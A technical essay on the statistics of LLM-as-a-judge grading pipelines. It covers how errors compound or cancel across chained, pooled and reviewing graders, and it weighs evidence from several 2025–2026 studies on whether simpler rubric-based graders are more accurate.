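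A claim about the models alone requires testing them in several scaffolds. The evaluator can divide the tasks among scaffolds, as among graders, so this requires no extra runs. Suppose scores on single tasks have a standard deviation of 40 points, and scaffold effects specific to each model have a standard deviation of 3.5 points. With 400 tasks in one scaffold, the standard error of a model's score is √(2² + 3.5²), or about 4.0 points. Splitting the same tasks between two scaffolds reduces it to about 3.2 points, and using four reduces it to about 2.7. Each task should be run in the same scaffold for every model, so that no model gets an easier combination. The evaluator has to set up and maintain each extra scaffold, and the result estimates a model's average performance across scaffolds, which will usually be lower than the best it can do.

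## How errors combine when grading stages are chained or pooled

A pipeline may use several models to grade the tested model's work. Stages **in series** each work on the previous stage's output. For example, one model summarises a long agent run, a second grades the summary and a third reviews the grade. Graders **in parallel** mark the same output separately, and the pipeline averages their scores or takes a vote. An early mistake in a series can cause errors in every later stage, whereas parallel graders can outvote one grader's mistake.

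### Three graders that are each right 85% of the time

Suppose each of three stages is right on 85% of outputs, and their mistakes are independent. If the stages run in series and all three must be right, they succeed 0.85³ = 61% of the time and fail 39% of the time. If they are parallel graders voting pass or fail, the majority is wrong only when two or three of them are:

3 × 0.15² × 0.85 + 0.15³ = 0.061

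The majority is therefore right 94% of the time.

Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) apply this arithmetic to medicine in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*. They reviewed 49 studies and found none that had measured how errors build up across graders. In their example, three GPT-4 graders check a hospital discharge summary for factual accuracy, medication safety and clarity. Li and colleagues recommend at most three stages in series, although the 39% combined error from three stages exceeds the 30% limit they propose for the least risky uses. They also give the error of a majority vote as 5.7%, which leaves out the case where all three graders are wrong.

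Suppose a summary must pass three checks, each by a grader that is right 85% of the time, and the graders' errors are independent. The chance that at least one verdict is wrong is 39%, but the final decision may still be right. A flawless summary passes all three checks 61% of the time. A summary with one flaw passes only if the relevant grader misses it and the other two are right, which happens 0.15 × 0.85² = 11% of the time. The combined check therefore rejects many good summaries but passes few flawed ones.

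Real graders tend to make mistakes on the same outputs. In a series where every stage must be right, this helps, because the mistakes fall on fewer outputs. With a correlation of 0.6, the formula from Li and colleagues gives a failure rate of 19% instead of 39%, even though their text describes the change as an increase. In a vote, the same correlation removes most of the benefit. A simple model assumes that the graders all give the same verdict on a share r of outputs and judge the rest independently:

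error of the majority = r × 0.15 + (1 − r) × 0.061

With r at 0.6, taking the majority vote of three graders triples the cost but only reduces the error rate from 15% to 11.4%.

Correlation also limits the benefit of averaging scores. If n graders are equally noisy and their errors have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average score is

variance of one grader × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) ÷ n

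A panel of n graders whose errors have a pairwise correlation of ρ is equivalent to n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) independent graders. Three graders correlated at 0.6 are equivalent to 3 ÷ 2.2, or about 1.4. Adding graders with the same correlation doesn't help much, because the panel can never be equivalent to more than 1 ÷ ρ independent graders, which is about 1.7 here.

The value of 0.6 was a rough guess that Li and colleagues took from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. This rate is not a correlation, because two graders who are both wrong about a pass/fail question always agree, even if their mistakes are independent.

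### Measured correlations between graders

Two preprints directly measured the correlation between graders' errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine graders from seven model families the MNLI test, in which they decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli then compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had graders choose the better of two responses.

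| Graders | Test | Error correlation | Worth in independent graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from seven families (Kohli) | MNLI | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| The same nine (Kohli) | RewardBench | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| Five small open models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | RewardBench 2 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | RewardBench 2 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| The same three (Hossain and colleagues) | PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.60 | 1.4 |

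For the three frontier models, the guess of 0.6 was about right.

Pooling graders did little to improve accuracy in Kohli's study. The panel was right on 72.0% of MNLI items, compared with 71.8% for its best member, and on 92.7% of RewardBench items, compared with 95.5% for its best member. This comparison is a little unfair to panels, because an evaluator needs human labels to know which grader is best. Even when all nine graders agreed on an MNLI item, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent graders of the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

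Li and colleagues recommend building panels from several model families to reduce correlation between graders, but the measurements below give that advice little support. Kohli found an average correlation of 0.39 between graders from different families and about 0.44 within families, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined graders from different families. Hossain and colleagues found almost the same correlation among frontier models from different providers (0.42) as among Gemini models (0.40). Mixing strong and weak graders reduced correlation far more, to an average of 0.07 between a frontier model and a small open model.

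However, less correlated errors don't guarantee a more accurate panel. On RewardBench 2, a panel of six frontier models and five small ones was worth 3.8 independent graders, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models in the table. The weaker graders diluted the stronger ones' votes. On PKU-SafeRLHF, where the frontier models were less accurate, the mixed panel was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the three frontier models.

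Faulty labels may explain some of the measured correlation. If a label is wrong, all the graders that judge the item correctly appear to make the same error. This matters most for accurate graders, which make few real errors. If 4% of labels were wrong and each grader made independent mistakes on 4% of outputs, the graders' errors would appear to correlate at about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues randomly changed up to 10% of the labels and found little effect, but they report this test only for the small open models, which were wrong on more than a third of pairs.

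*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gave three language-model graders 84 pairs that a cheaper type of grader had confidently misjudged. They repeated the mistake in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected if their errors were independent. But in a sample of 72 errors on pairs that several people had rated, the raters were unanimous on only 10, so some of these mistakes may be defensible answers.

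*RoPoLL* (2026) reports average correlations of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.71 between 13 graders' scores on three datasets. These figures don't show how many errors the graders share. Some outputs are better than others, so good graders' scores should correlate even if their errors don't.

Errors are most correlated when a panel consists of repeated runs of a single grader. For the coding benchmark *SWE Atlas* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 graded 510 rubric items five times each and gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of them, so a vote over the five runs would correct almost none of its mistakes.

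Shared errors can also make a difference between two systems look significant when it isn't. Ten graders who each compare 100 pairs of responses cast 1,000 votes, but the test still contains only 100 pairs. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, treating every vote as independent gave a test statistic of 2.03, just above the usual threshold of 1.96. Treating each pair as one observation gave 1.52. In 28% of the 100-pair samples they drew from one category of RewardBench 2, only the first method found a significant difference. In mathematics, this happened in at most 2% of samples.

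### When a reviewing stage helps

A reviewing stage receives the first grader's verdict and can change it. Let a be the first grader's accuracy, c the share of wrong verdicts that the reviewer corrects, and h the share of right verdicts that it overturns. The accuracy after review is

a × (1 − h) + (1 − a) × c

This is higher than a only if

c × (1 − a) > h × a

A second grader that reviews the first grader's verdicts improves accuracy only if it corrects more verdicts than it spoils. This is harder when the first grader is more accurate, because there are fewer wrong verdicts to correct and more right ones to spoil. Suppose the first grader is right 85% of the time, and the reviewer corrects half of the wrong verdicts and overturns 10% of the right ones. Accuracy becomes 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.84, slightly lower than without the reviewer. For the reviewer to help at 85% accuracy, the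 share of wrong verdicts it corrects must be more than 5.7 times the share of right verdicts it overturns. At 95% accuracy, it must be more than 19 times.

*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) uses the same equation for models that revise their own answers. It shows that if c and h stay constant, repeated rounds move accuracy towards c ÷ (c + h). For the reviewer above, this is 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or 83%, so the reviewer raises the accuracy of any grader that is right less than 83% of the time and lowers the accuracy of any grader that is right more often.

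Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, counted both kinds of change in a pilot study. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 100 olympiad mathematics problems and got 52 right. Different reviewers then accepted or rejected the same answers, and Gemini could revise each rejected answer once.

| Reviewer | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Final accuracy |
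|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite itself | 9 of 48 | 3 of 52 | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 12 of 48 | 0 of 52 | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 of 48 | 0 of 52 | 52% |

The gain from gpt-oss-20b was statistically significant, but the gain from self-review was not. Self-review also started from a low accuracy, which left many errors to repair. With the same rates but a starting accuracy of 85%, self-review would have lowered accuracy to about 83%.

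In grading, a bad reviewer could do more damage. When Gemini reviewed its own work, it wrongly rejected 18 of the 52 right answers, but when asked to revise them, it returned the same answer in 15 cases. A pipeline that reverses every rejected pass/fail verdict would not have this protection. But reversing a wrong pass/fail verdict always corrects it, while a revised mathematics answer can be wrong in a new way. If a reviewer rejected verdicts at the same rates as in this study and the pipeline reversed every one, an initial grading accuracy of 85% would fall to 68% with self-review and rise to 92% with gpt-oss-20b as the reviewer. These figures only illustrate the condition, because the rates come from checking mathematics answers and could be quite different for grades.

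Other data on self-correction show the same dependence on starting accuracy. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of materials science, five models improved 233 answers by reviewing them but made 342 worse. The loss was 2.6% on easy questions and 1.1% on hard ones, where fewer of the original answers were right.

There is less direct evidence on reviewing grades. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) asked models to reconsider their own verdicts, and nearly all combinations of model and prompt did worse afterwards. The graders were older models such as GPT-4o, and a single person had labelled each output. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of models that assess other models' judgements, warns that these models share biases with the judges they assess and mostly check whether a judgement is consistent rather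 than true.

A second-stage reviewer is more likely to improve accuracy if it reviews only doubtful verdicts. Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, had Qwen 2.5 72B grade short science answers ten times each and withheld a grade when too few runs agreed. For correct/incorrect grades, requiring more agreement raised accuracy on the remaining answers from 77.4% to 81.1%, but reduced the share of answers graded from 98.2% to 85.6%. These figures imply that only about 52% of the additional withheld grades were right. A reviewer that corrects half of the wrong grades it sees and overturns a tenth of the right ones would lower accuracy from 85% to 84%, but would raise it from 52% to about 71% if it did as well on difficult cases as on ordinary ones.

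A reviewer can make individual verdicts less accurate on average while making the majority vote more accurate. Suppose nine graders mark each of two outputs. Eight are right about the first output and four about the second, so the majority is right only about the first. After review, six are right about the first and five about the second. The number of right verdicts has fallen from 12 to 11, but the majority is now right about both outputs. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) makes this point about models that revise several answers before voting.

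### Information lost between stages

A stage in a chain can also remove information that later stages need. Suppose a model summarises an agent's run for a grader, and the summary keeps the decisive detail 80% of the time. If the grader is right 95% of the time with the detail and 50% without it, its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 86%. A reviewer that reads only the summary cannot recover the missing detail, however capable it is. Giving later stages the original run as well as the summary would avoid this problem.

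Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, measured a related loss in a pipeline that writes financial reports. One agent extracts figures from company filings, a second calculates changes, a third writes the report and a fourth reviews it without seeing the filings. Singh and Pawar changed 346 figures after the first stage and asked GPT-4o, also without the filings, to find the errors at each stage. It found 72.0% of the errors in the extracted figures, 60.4% after the calculations, 53.2% in the written report and 50.9% after the review. In their illustration, a false cost of $71.2 billion first becomes an 8.3% increase and then "significant cost headwinds", a phrase in which a reader may notice nothing wrong.

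Singh and Pawar also compared when to run code that checks the pipeline's numbers against reference data. Without checks, 60.7% of the errors survived, compared with 58.4% with a check at the end and 16.2% with a check after every agent. They conclude that timing matters more than the checking method. But the end check could only flag errors, while the earlier checks could also pass corrections to the next agent. In another of their experiments, a similar number matcher still found 67.1% of the errors at the last stage, so an end check that could send reports back might have removed many of them.

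These percentages don't transfer to grading pipelines, where graders usually produce short verdicts instead of rewriting a report, and often have the original output and a rubric. Singh and Pawar also inserted numerical errors, which are easier to define and trace than a mistaken judgement about an argument. The same mechanism still applies to any grader that sees only an earlier model's summary or explanation.

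The handover between stages can also fail if a parser can't read a model's verdict. Biskupski and Kleber found that Gemini 1.5 Pro often left out a closing bracket or added spaces to its verdict, and they had to rewrite their parser to accept these answers. Fixed rules can also misread free text, as MMAD's spelling rule did. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a rule-based grader agreed with the final human-checked labels on 83.8% of 240 replies, compared with 97.1% for a model grader.

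A pipeline needs a rule for unreadable verdicts, and that rule can introduce bias. Tanveer counted an empty or unreadable review as acceptance. In an early run, a provider's rate limit cut off 29% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews, and each one counted as an approval. Tanveer shortened the input and repeated the experiment, but 16% of that model's reviews were still unreadable. Treating unreadable reviews as acceptances may have prevented some repairs and contributed to the reviewer's low rate of false rejections.

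A verdict that parses correctly may still rest on poor evidence. In *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, Rahman (2026) gave 60 consumer complaints to GLM-5.2, each in a clean version and three degraded ones (compressed, incomplete and contradictory). In the first of three stages, 51% of outputs parsed correctly with clean evidence and 85% with compressed evidence. A pipeline that discarded unreadable outputs would therefore have kept more of the compressed cases than of the clean ones, and the higher parsing rate made the compressed evidence look better.

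The second stage, an audit, flagged the damage in all 141 readable outputs where the evidence was damaged. The third stage was meant to resolve the problem but recovered none of its 112 readable cases. Detecting that information is missing doesn't restore it, but the zero recoveries are weak evidence about how well such stages work in general. Rahman ran the experiment only once, with one model, and measured success by the model's own judgement of validity, so a model that correctly reported inadequate evidence may have counted as a failure.

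### Adding up rubric items

A rubric pools verdicts on different questions about the same output. Suppose a rubric has 20 equally weighted items, and the grader has a 10% chance of misjudging each one, independently of the others. If an output meets ten items, the grader will on average wrongly fail one of them and wrongly pass one of the other ten. These errors cancel in the expected score, but the score for a single output still has a standard deviation of √(20 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 1.3 items, or about 7 points out of 100. The standard deviation of the mean score over 100 outputs is about 0.7 points.

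The errors cancel fully here only because the output meets half the items. As with pass/fail verdicts on whole outputs, the grader's errors lower high scores, so an output that meets 18 items has an expected score of 82% instead of 90%.

Adding rubric items doesn't cancel leniency that the grader applies to all of them. If a grader passes every item an output meets and 20% of the items the output doesn't meet, an output that meets half the items scores 60% on average. The extra 10 points remain whether the rubric has 20 items or 200. Deng and colleagues found this kind of leniency when Qwen 2.5 72B graded answers on a five-category scale. The model often marked irrelevant answers as partially correct, although it also made some errors in the other direction. Its agreement with human labels was 76% with two categories and 57% with five.

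A good or bad overall impression can also push many item verdicts in the same direction. If the errors on the 20 items have a correlation of 0.3, then by the formula for panels, the 20 items are equivalent to only about three independent ones. The standard deviation for one output rises from 7 points to 17.

Unequal weights can magnify errors too. With five equally weighted items and a 10% error rate on each, independent mistakes give a score a standard deviation of about 13 points. If one item carries 60% of the weight and the others 10% each, the standard deviation rises to about 19 points, because a single mistake on the heavy item moves the score by 60 points.

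Pass thresholds can turn a small error in average scores into a large error in pass rates. Suppose an output must meet at least eight of ten items to pass, and the grader has a 5% chance of misjudging each item, independently of the others. An output that meets exactly eight scores 77% on average, 3 points too low, but it fails 31% of the time. An output that meets seven passes by mistake only 10% of the time. If every output from a model met exactly eight items, the pipeline would report a pass rate of about 69% when the true rate was 100%.

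## The argument that simpler graders are more reliable

If errors build up from stage to stage and reviewers can spoil correct verdicts, the safest grader may be the one with the fewest parts. The argument for simple graders rests on four premises:

1. Every added step can fail.
2. Tuned steps overfit, which means they learn the quirks of the data they were tuned on and do worse on other data.
3. More settings give an evaluator more room to choose a favourable result.
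4. Simple graders are easier to check.

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND report by Dev and colleagues, is the most direct test of this argument. It recommends grading with one rubric in one call by default, as the "most accurate, cheapest, and most reliable method". Its data support part of that recommendation.

### Five grading methods on four benchmarks

Dev and colleagues compared five ways of using a model to grade an open-ended response:

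- With a **single rubric**, the grader receives the experts' own rubric, the question and the response in one call.
- In **metaprompting**, a model first rewrites the rubric, adding an expert persona, decision rules and worked examples.
- With a **list of items**, the grader checks each required element in a separate call, and code adds up the yes-or-no verdicts.
- In **criteria decomposition**, OpenAI's o4-mini splits the rubric into criteria and subcriteria, and an algorithm fits their weights to synthetic examples.
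- In **prompt optimisation**, a software framework called DSPy repeatedly rewrites the instructions and adds sample gradings to reduce the error on synthetic examples.

They tested these methods on 235 school essays (PERSUADE, scored 1 to 6), 596 model replies to harmful requests (HarmBench, 0 to 3), 48 answers about laboratory biology (BioTAQ, with 1 to 22 required items each) and 70 runs by agents ordering DNA (TwistDNA, 0 to 6). The graders were Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

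The measure is normalised mean absolute error, the average over all responses of

|grader's score − experts' score| ÷ (highest possible score − lowest possible score)

An error of one point on an essay counts as 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2. The table averages each method's error over the five graders. Dev and colleagues used the list of items only on the two biology benchmarks, and criteria decomposition only on the other two.

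| Method | PERSUADE | HarmBench | BioTAQ | TwistDNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 0.129 | 0.119 | 0.168 | 0.058 |
| Metaprompting | 0.135 | 0.454 | 0.182 | 0.117 |
| List of items | – | – | 0.146 | 0.092 |
| Criteria decomposition | 0.156 | 0.257 | – | – |
| Prompt optimisation | 0.258 | 0.205 | 0.215 | 0.190 |

The single rubric had the lowest error in 14 of the 20 combinations of grader and benchmark and tied for lowest in another. It was also cheap. GPT-4.1 graded 47 essays in 10 seconds for about $0.19, while a non-expert took five hours and cost $300. GPT-4.1 was slightly more accurate than the three non-experts who graded essays. On BioTAQ, its lead over three other non-experts was not statistically significant.

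The report's headline result, that the single rubric cut error by 9 to 25 percentage points, is based on a comparison of the five graders with two weaker ones. The weaker graders also used a single rubric, so the result measures the benefit of a better model. They were GPT-4.1 nano on TwistDNA and Prometheus, an open model trained for grading, on HarmBench. The evidence about simplicity comes from comparing the rows of the table.

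Three of the five exceptions are on BioTAQ, where the list of items beat the single rubric for Claude 3.5 Haiku and both mini models. Haiku's error was 0.263 with the rubric and 0.155 with the list. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a difference that large, although Dev and colleagues treat the list's advantages as possibly due to chance because the error bars overlap. Haiku's two 95% intervals overlap by only 0.001, and they imply a standard error of about 0.04 for the difference of 0.108, even if the two sets of errors are unrelated. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did slightly better with the single rubric, and Dev and colleagues suggest that smaller models struggle to apply many criteria in one call.

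The list also matches how people score BioTAQ, where each item is worth one point. Experts give an essay one overall score, so a grader that scores its parts separately has to estimate how much weight the experts gave each part. The single rubric did better than the list for all five graders on TwistDNA, which experts score on one scale of task success.

### Errors that hardly depend on the grader

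The most striking evidence for simpler graders comes from HarmBench, where GPT-4.1's error was 0.098 with the single rubric and more than four times as high with a rewritten rubric or an optimised prompt.

| Grader | Single rubric | Decomposed criteria | Rewritten rubric | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.098 | 0.235 | 0.436 | 0.469 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.114 | 0.218 | 0.436 | 0.116 |
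| GPT-4o | 0.105 | 0.196 | 0.524 | 0.138 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.146 | 0.251 | 0.437 | 0.149 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.133 | 0.387 | 0.437 | 0.153 |

GPT-4.1's result with the optimised prompt is not typical. The other four graders did almost as well with optimised prompts as with the single rubric.

The rewritten rubric produces a stranger pattern, in which four graders of different ability, from two companies, all have errors of 0.436 or 0.437. The significance tests in the report's appendix cover 482 of the replies. Over those replies, the four graders' total errors, converted back to rubric points, differ by at most 2 points with the rewritten rubric and by up to 69 with the single rubric.

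The most likely explanation is that these graders gave nearly every reply the same score. Such a grader's error depends only on the experts' scores, so it would be the same for every model. For example, if experts gave 56% of replies a 0 and 44% a 3, any grader that always answered 0 would have an error of 0.44. The same pattern appears with optimised prompts on TwistDNA, where four graders have an error of 0.188 and their test results, including the standard error, match to four decimal places.

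This is an inference from the summary figures, since Dev and colleagues don't report constant scores. The models might have judged the replies badly, or the pipeline might have failed to read their scores and filled in a default. A quick check of the spread of scores would have revealed either problem.

If the inference is right, these cells show how much error an unnoticed broken step adds, but little about how well a working version would grade. Without HarmBench, there is little evidence against rewritten rubrics on two of the three remaining benchmarks, where their average error was within 0.014 of the single rubric's. On the third, TwistDNA, they did much worse than the single rubric with three graders and about as well with the other two.

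This doesn't explain decomposition's errors on HarmBench, because they vary between graders. They may come from how decomposition combines scores. HarmBench's expert score is the sum of three people's yes-or-no votes, so it is 0 or 3 whenever they agree. A weighted average of nine subcriteria will often fall in between. If a refusal gets one point out of three on every subcriterion because it is clear and relevant, it scores 1 instead of 0, which is an error of 0.33.

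### How far the RAND results generalise

All five graders are now old, and four come from OpenAI. Dev and colleagues left out reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, because they cost more and their results are harder to reproduce. Newer models may follow a long rubric more accurately in one call, which would favour the single rubric, but they may also carry out complicated instructions without failing, which would favour the alternatives.

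The graded work was fairly easy too. Schoolchildren wrote the essays, and a small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the biology answers. The results are therefore weak evidence about grading a model more capable than the grader. Dev and colleagues add that some of these benchmarks may be close to the point where faulty labels and ambiguous questions hide further improvement.

Absolute error also limits the conclusion because it doesn't distinguish bias from random error. By this measure, a grader that always scores 0.10 too high is better than one that is off by 0.15 equally often in each direction, even though only the second grader's average score approaches the true value over hundreds of responses.

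The study also does not measure reliability in the sense of repeatability. Dev and colleagues ran each pipeline once at temperature zero and compared its scores with the experts'. Their results are evidence about accuracy, but they also call the single rubric the most reliable method in their recommendation.

### Multi-step grading on other tasks

*Rethinking LLM Judges*, a study of mathematics grading from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, supports the premise that extra steps can make grading worse. On two sets of human-graded competition solutions, three popular multi-step methods consistently did worse than simpler strategies. In G-Eval, the grader first writes its own evaluation steps. In Chain-of-Verification, it writes and answers questions that check its first verdict. In Debate, several copies of a model exchange arguments before a decision.

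The most dependable strategy was a single pass in which the grader compared the student's solution with a reference answer. It ranked among the top three for correlation with human grades on all five models tested and came first on three. Some of this success may come from the reference rather than the single pass, because a grader with a reference doesn't have to solve the problem itself. A multi-step grader could also use a reference.

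The same study found that the effect of chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before scoring, depends on the form of the reasoning. Free-form reasoning often made grades less consistent and had no significant effect on performance. Structured reasoning brought agreement with human grades back to the level of a single pass without reasoning, and often above it. The pattern was strongest for reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, the type that Dev and colleagues excluded. Some added structure therefore helped, even though it complicated the prompt.

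Splitting an answer into separate claims has had mixed results with newer graders. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) tested four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, on judging whether reference material supports an answer. It compared grading each claim separately with applying a matched rubric to the whole answer. The whole-answer rubric was 7.25 to 15.5 points more accurate on ASQA, a set of questions with long answers, and 1.75 to 7 points more accurate on QAMPARI, where answers are long lists. On another dataset, splitting the answer was at least as accurate with every grader and significantly more accurate with two of them.

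The complexity of the rubric may explain some of this variation. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) compared essay grading with whole rubrics and with rubrics split into parts. For an assignment whose rubric contained many complicated decisions, four of the five split versions agreed better with people than the whole rubric did. The best had a rank correlation of 0.464, compared with 0.437 for the whole rubric. For two assignments with simpler rubrics, the whole rubric beat three of the four split versions. Results also depended on how the pipeline combined the parts, and one cautious rule for comparing essays was very sensitive to disagreement on any single criterion.

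The explanation is plausible and fits the RAND finding that smaller models did better with one item at a time. But it rests on a handful of assignments and small differences in correlation.

### SESSE's sub-questions

*SESSE*, a preprint from Apple (Lee, Delgeanu and Youssef, 2026), uses a more elaborate form of decomposition, building sub-questions from the grader's own mistakes. The grader first chooses the better of two responses for each example in a development set. For the examples it gets wrong, it writes questions of the form "If this condition applies, which response is better in this respect?" The pipeline groups these questions into 25 clusters and removes near-duplicates. For a new pair of responses, the grader selects the relevant clusters and answers their questions with A, B or "not applicable", and whichever of A and B gets more votes wins.

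Lee and colleagues tested this on 1,000 held-out pairs from RewardBench. For comparison, they had the same models choose a winner in one call after free-form reasoning. The accuracies below exclude pairs on which the sub-questions tied.

| Grader | One call | Sub-questions | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.5% | 93.3% | 3.5% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 88.0% | 82.0% | 2.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 69.8% | 66.3% | 21.3% |

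The difference was statistically significant for every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash. Leaving out ties makes the sub-questions look better, because the one-call grader gets more than half of the tied pairs right. If each tie is counted as a guess with a 50% chance of being right, the gap grows from 1.2 to about 1.8 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 3.5 to about 6.3 points for Qwen.

Decomposition did worst with the weaker graders, the reverse of the RAND result on BioTAQ. The tasks may explain the difference. BioTAQ's items came from experts and needed only a yes or no, while SESSE's grader had to write its own questions and decide which of them applied. Qwen did no better when Gemini wrote the questions for it, so poor questions were probably not the main problem.

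The averages combine large gains and large losses. On prompts a model should refuse, explicit questions about refusal raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 75.9% to 91.5%. On prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless, accuracy fell by 27% in relative terms, because the pipeline applied safety questions where they didn't belong. The extra structure might therefore help an evaluator who cares mainly about refusals, but it would hurt one who tests for excessive caution.

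SESSE needs about 282 calls for each pair with ten questions per cluster, but Gemini 2.5 Flash was already at its best with two. Its accuracy stayed between 92.7% and 93.3% from two questions to ten, so most of those calls didn't help, but they did little harm. The first premise might suggest that adding steps makes a grader steadily worse, but it may only make the grader more expensive to run.

### Tuning on synthetic examples

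The RAND report is a good test of whether tuned steps overfit, because it gives the error of decomposed grading on both the synthetic essays used for tuning and real essays. The table uses the same arrangement of two criteria with three subcriteria each.

| Grader | Decomposed, synthetic essays | Decomposed, real essays | Single rubric, real essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.090 | 0.142 | 0.128 |
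| GPT-4o mini | 0.109 | 0.167 | 0.129 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.110 | 0.180 | 0.136 |

Errors were 50% to 65% higher on real essays. Decomposition did worse than the single rubric with all three graders, although a developer who saw only the first column might have expected it to do better.

Dev and colleagues guarded against ordinary overfitting with cross-validation, which fits the weights on some of the 85 synthetic essays and tests them on the rest. This protects against learning the quirks of particular essays, but not against differences between synthetic and real essays. GPT-4.1 wrote each synthetic essay to match a target score, and the pipeline kept it only if o4-mini gave it the same score. That filter probably removed many borderline essays, which are the hardest to grade. Some of the rise in error may therefore come from the real essays being harder to grade rather than from badly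 fitted weights.

The optimised prompt for essays, as printed in the report, asks for a score from 1 to 4, although the benchmark runs from 1 to 6. It also replaces the experts' descriptions of each score with a short list of qualities. A grader that mapped the six-point scale evenly onto four points would give an essay worth 3.5 a score of 2.5, an error of 0.2. GPT-4.1's error with its optimised prompt was 0.202, and three of the other graders had errors of 0.3 or more. The optimiser was supposed to minimise error on synthetic essays scored with the original rubric, so either those essays rarely scored above 4 or the optimiser failed to find a better prompt.

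On TwistDNA, the synthetic examples may have had too little variety. The pipeline discards new examples that are too similar to existing ones, but Dev and colleagues set the similarity limit there at 0.9999, where 1 means identical, so the filter would have let almost everything through. Tuning a prompt on near-copies could easily lead to the constant scores that the TwistDNA results suggest, although Dev and colleagues don't test this explanation.

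Tuning on real examples seems less risky. SESSE drew its questions from 1,985 real pairs and tested them on other pairs from the same benchmark. With its strongest grader it lost only about a point, though it still didn't beat the untuned grader. Overfitting also can't explain the failures of metaprompting, which didn't tune against scored examples. The RAND results are therefore strong evidence against trusting a grader just because it does well on synthetic data, but weaker evidence against tuning in general.

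### Room to choose a favourable result

Reporting only the best of many settings inflates a score, as in the earlier example of a developer with six scaffolds. Messing calculates the size of this effect for Chatbot Arena, where Meta tested 27 private variants of Llama 4 before launch and published only the top scorer. If the variants are equally good, the expected gain is

expected highest of 27 random draws × standard deviation of the pipeline's noise

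The highest of 27 draws from a bell curve is on average about two standard deviations above the mean. The table gives the gain in Elo points, the unit of the chess rating system. The first column of results comes from 4,676 matches, with a median of 163 per model. The second projects the gain at 3,464 votes per model, the typical number when a model joins the live leaderboard.

| How the matches are judged | Gain, 4,676 matches | Gain, 3,464 votes per model |
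|---|---|---|
| One grader, one prompt | 56 | 41 |
| One grader, five prompts | 46 | – |
| Three graders, one prompt | 46 | – |
| Three graders, five prompts | 32 | 7 |
| Human votes | 45 | 10 |

A 56-point lead means winning about 58% of matches against an equal rival. With more votes, a gain of 41 points is still possible under the simplest pipeline, because extra matches don't reduce the noise from the choice of grader and prompt. Averaging over fifteen combinations of grader and prompt reduces the possible gain to 7 points, slightly less than with human votes.

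This contradicts the premise that more parts give more room for gaming. Even for a pipeline with one grader, someone had to choose that grader and its prompt from many candidates. Averaging several candidates makes a lucky choice matter less. Messing also cites a re-analysis of research that used language models to label text. A dishonest researcher could have reversed the direction of 68% of the statistically significant effects just by choosing a suitable model and prompt.

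Messing's figures assume that the developer can exploit differences between graders and prompts. A benchmark organiser can remove part of that freedom without any averaging by fixing one grader and one prompt before anyone submits a model. Developers could still submit many variants and keep the one that this grader happens to score highest. Averaging helps less if the developer can choose the panel's graders after seeing the results.

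The premise does hold for settings that the evaluator tunes. Dev and colleagues tried 51 combinations of grader, decomposing model and number of criteria on their synthetic essays. With GPT-4.1 mini as the grader, the error ranged from 0.068 to 0.107, depending only on how a model had split the rubric. An evaluator who wanted a particular result could search these options for it, whereas the experts' original rubric offers no such choice.

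### Which graders are easier to check

A short prompt containing the experts' own rubric takes little time to review, and it gives people and models the same instructions. Every rewritten version needs a new review, and the RAND appendices show how easily a review can miss something. Dev and colleagues had a person check the wording and weights of the decomposed rubrics, who made no changes. But the decomposed essay rubric rewards evidence "from source texts", even though the students had none and the instructions for human graders say that none are expected. It also gives almost half the total weight to structure and coherence.

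The rewritten essay rubric doesn't assign a score to every essay. It rates five aspects of an essay from 1 to 6 and gives rules for turning the ratings into a score. A score of 4 requires at least level 4 in three of the aspects, and a score of 3 requires at least one aspect at level 2. An essay at level 3 in every aspect satisfies no rule, so its score is undefined. Graders were still about as accurate with this rubric as with the original.

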